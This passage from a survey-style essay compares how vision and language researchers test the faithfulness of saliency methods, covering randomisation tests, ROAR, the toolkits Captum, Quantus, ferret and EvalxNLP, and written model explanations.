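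The form of the input explains some of the differences. Tests that add faint noise to the input are easy to run on pixels, but Jacovi and Goldberg found them hard to apply to words. Text also allows tests that images don't, such as one by Zaman and Belinkov that Madsen and colleagues describe. It applies a saliency method to the same sentence in several languages and checks whether the scores of matching words agree. A faithful method could fail this test, because a model may process two languages differently. But randomising a model's weights leaves the input unchanged, so the form of the input can't have prevented researchers from using that test on text.

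Randomisation tests may have seemed less urgent for text models. According to Adebayo and colleagues, the visual appeal of maps had often guided the design of saliency methods. The resulting failure is easy to see on images, because a bird's outline remains in the map even after the model's weights are randomised. Highlighted words have no outline to recognise. This would explain why randomisation tests began in vision, though it is an inference from the kind of failure, not something the researchers give as their reason.

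The dispute over attention is the best-documented influence on what language researchers tested, because the later papers name it as their starting point. It may also have delayed other tests, but this is less certain. The dates are consistent with a delay, since randomisation and ROAR were first applied to text the year after Bastings and Filippova urged researchers to turn from attention to saliency methods. However, Kokhlikyan and colleagues present their work as a response to the vision literature.

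### What the toolkits measure

Software came too late to have started the split. Quantus dates from 2023 and EvalxNLP from 2025. But toolkits make some tests much easier to run than others, so they can keep old habits going. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *EvalxNLP*, compare their own toolkit with earlier ones:

| Toolkit | Designed for | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Captum | general use | infidelity and sensitivity |
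| Quantus | several kinds of data | more than 30 metrics, none specific to text |
| ferret | text | six metrics, with datasets that include human rationales |
| EvalxNLP | text classification | four metrics of faithfulness, three of agreement with rationales, two of how concentrated the scores are |

Captum has 22 saliency methods but only two ways to test them. Quantus is mainly a collection of tests, in categories that include robustness, randomisation and localisation (whether a map marks the right region). *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which Quantus covered 6 of 12 desirable properties of explanations, the most of any toolkit.

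EvalxNLP takes its three plausibility scores from *ERASER*. It replaces comprehensiveness and sufficiency with versions that randomly weaken tokens instead of removing them entirely, because Dhaini and colleagues consider full removal inaccurate. In their trial on film reviews, DeepLIFT scored best on faithfulness, integrated gradients gave the most concentrated scores, and SHAP agreed most closely with people.

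EvalxNLP has no randomisation test, and Dhaini and colleagues list sensitivity as a possible addition. Someone who used only EvalxNLP could choose a method whose maps hardly depend on the model's learned weights, as long as those maps did well on the other scores. Quantus can detect that fault, but its users would have to add the usual scores for agreement with human rationales.

A count of tests by type of data would show how far the two fields have diverged. The review by Dembinsky and colleagues sorts its 362 publications into 41 groups of metrics but gives no such count, because it treats most metrics as independent of the data format. It does show how unevenly researchers have developed the tests:

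| Group of metrics | Publications |
|---|---|
| Removing or changing parts in order of their scores | 75 |
| Retraining a model | 10 |
| Randomising weights | 5 |
| Randomising training data | 2 |

These figures count papers that introduced a metric or a variant, not papers that used one. Randomisation may have a low count because few people saw a need to modify it. The review also lists 30 earlier surveys, one restricted to computer vision and none to language. This is weak evidence of where researchers' interest lies, since several of the surveys cover all kinds of data.

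### When models began to explain themselves

A generative language model can write a reason for its answer, which no image classifier of 2018 could do. Even before chat models, two of the datasets in *ERASER*, CoS-E and e-SNLI, included reasons that people wrote in their own words, but DeYoung and colleagues used only the words that people had highlighted. Jacovi and Goldberg warned in 2020 that a system trained to imitate human explanations will mainly learn to produce plausible ones, which are not guaranteed to be faithful.

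By 2025, Dhaini and colleagues' EvalxNLP toolkit was sending its saliency scores to a Llama model to be described in ordinary language. In one example, the classifier gets the review "A masterpiece of how not to make a movie" wrong. Dhaini and colleagues deliberately don't prompt Llama to explain the mistake, because its answer might be unfaithful. Their 20 test users tried the toolkit before it had this feature, so there is no evidence yet that the descriptions help. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend testing the saliency map behind such a description, which they don't regard as an explanation in its own right. That is sensible, but the description should be checked too, because a language model can misreport the scores.

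Researchers can also use saliency methods to compare which parts of the input a model relies on when it gives an answer and when it explains that answer, as Parcalabescu and Frank did for vision-language models. A difference doesn't prove that the explanation is false, because choosing an answer and writing a sentence are different tasks.

Generative models also changed the saliency tests. Retraining these models is impractical, so studies from 2026 such as Nguyen's have in effect returned to the 2016 deletion test, which causes the distribution shift that ROAR was meant to avoid.

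Tests for written explanations are at an earlier stage. Dembinsky and colleagues, whose search ended in January 2025, found that 25 of the 41 groups of metrics in their review apply to saliency scores. They found only 2 that researchers had used on written explanations, but judged that 15 more could be adapted.

### Sensible specialisation or historical accident?

Separate tests are reasonable, because a film review has no equivalent of a box around an object and a photograph has no equivalent of translation. Jacovi and Goldberg expect a method to be faithful enough for some tasks and not for others. If so, a result on images is weak evidence about text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their randomisation tests.

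Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, finds the same pattern in the histories of saliency maps for images, attention for text, and explanations of models that process graphs. Researchers first propose a method and show that it works in a simple setting. A new kind of test then casts doubt on it, and later tests contradict each other, so it is unclear when the method is reliable. If she is right, researchers in each field have spent years rediscovering faults that were already known in another.

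Her comparison changes both the method and the data, and many young fields might go through similar stages, so the dates of the transfers are stronger evidence for her view. Randomisation and retraining worked on text without any new technique. Researchers were replacing words with zeros in 2016 and continued for several years, although a vision study had proposed a remedy for the same problem in images by 2017.

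Vision and language researchers have the most reason to differ in the details of a test, such as what to remove and what to put in its place. They have much less reason to differ in their controls, since a random ranking, a model with randomised weights and a second model that ignores the planted cue are as necessary for text as for images. Following separate customs can also create apparent differences between images and text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues followed each field's custom when choosing how to compare maps, and that choice probably produced most of the contrast they reported.
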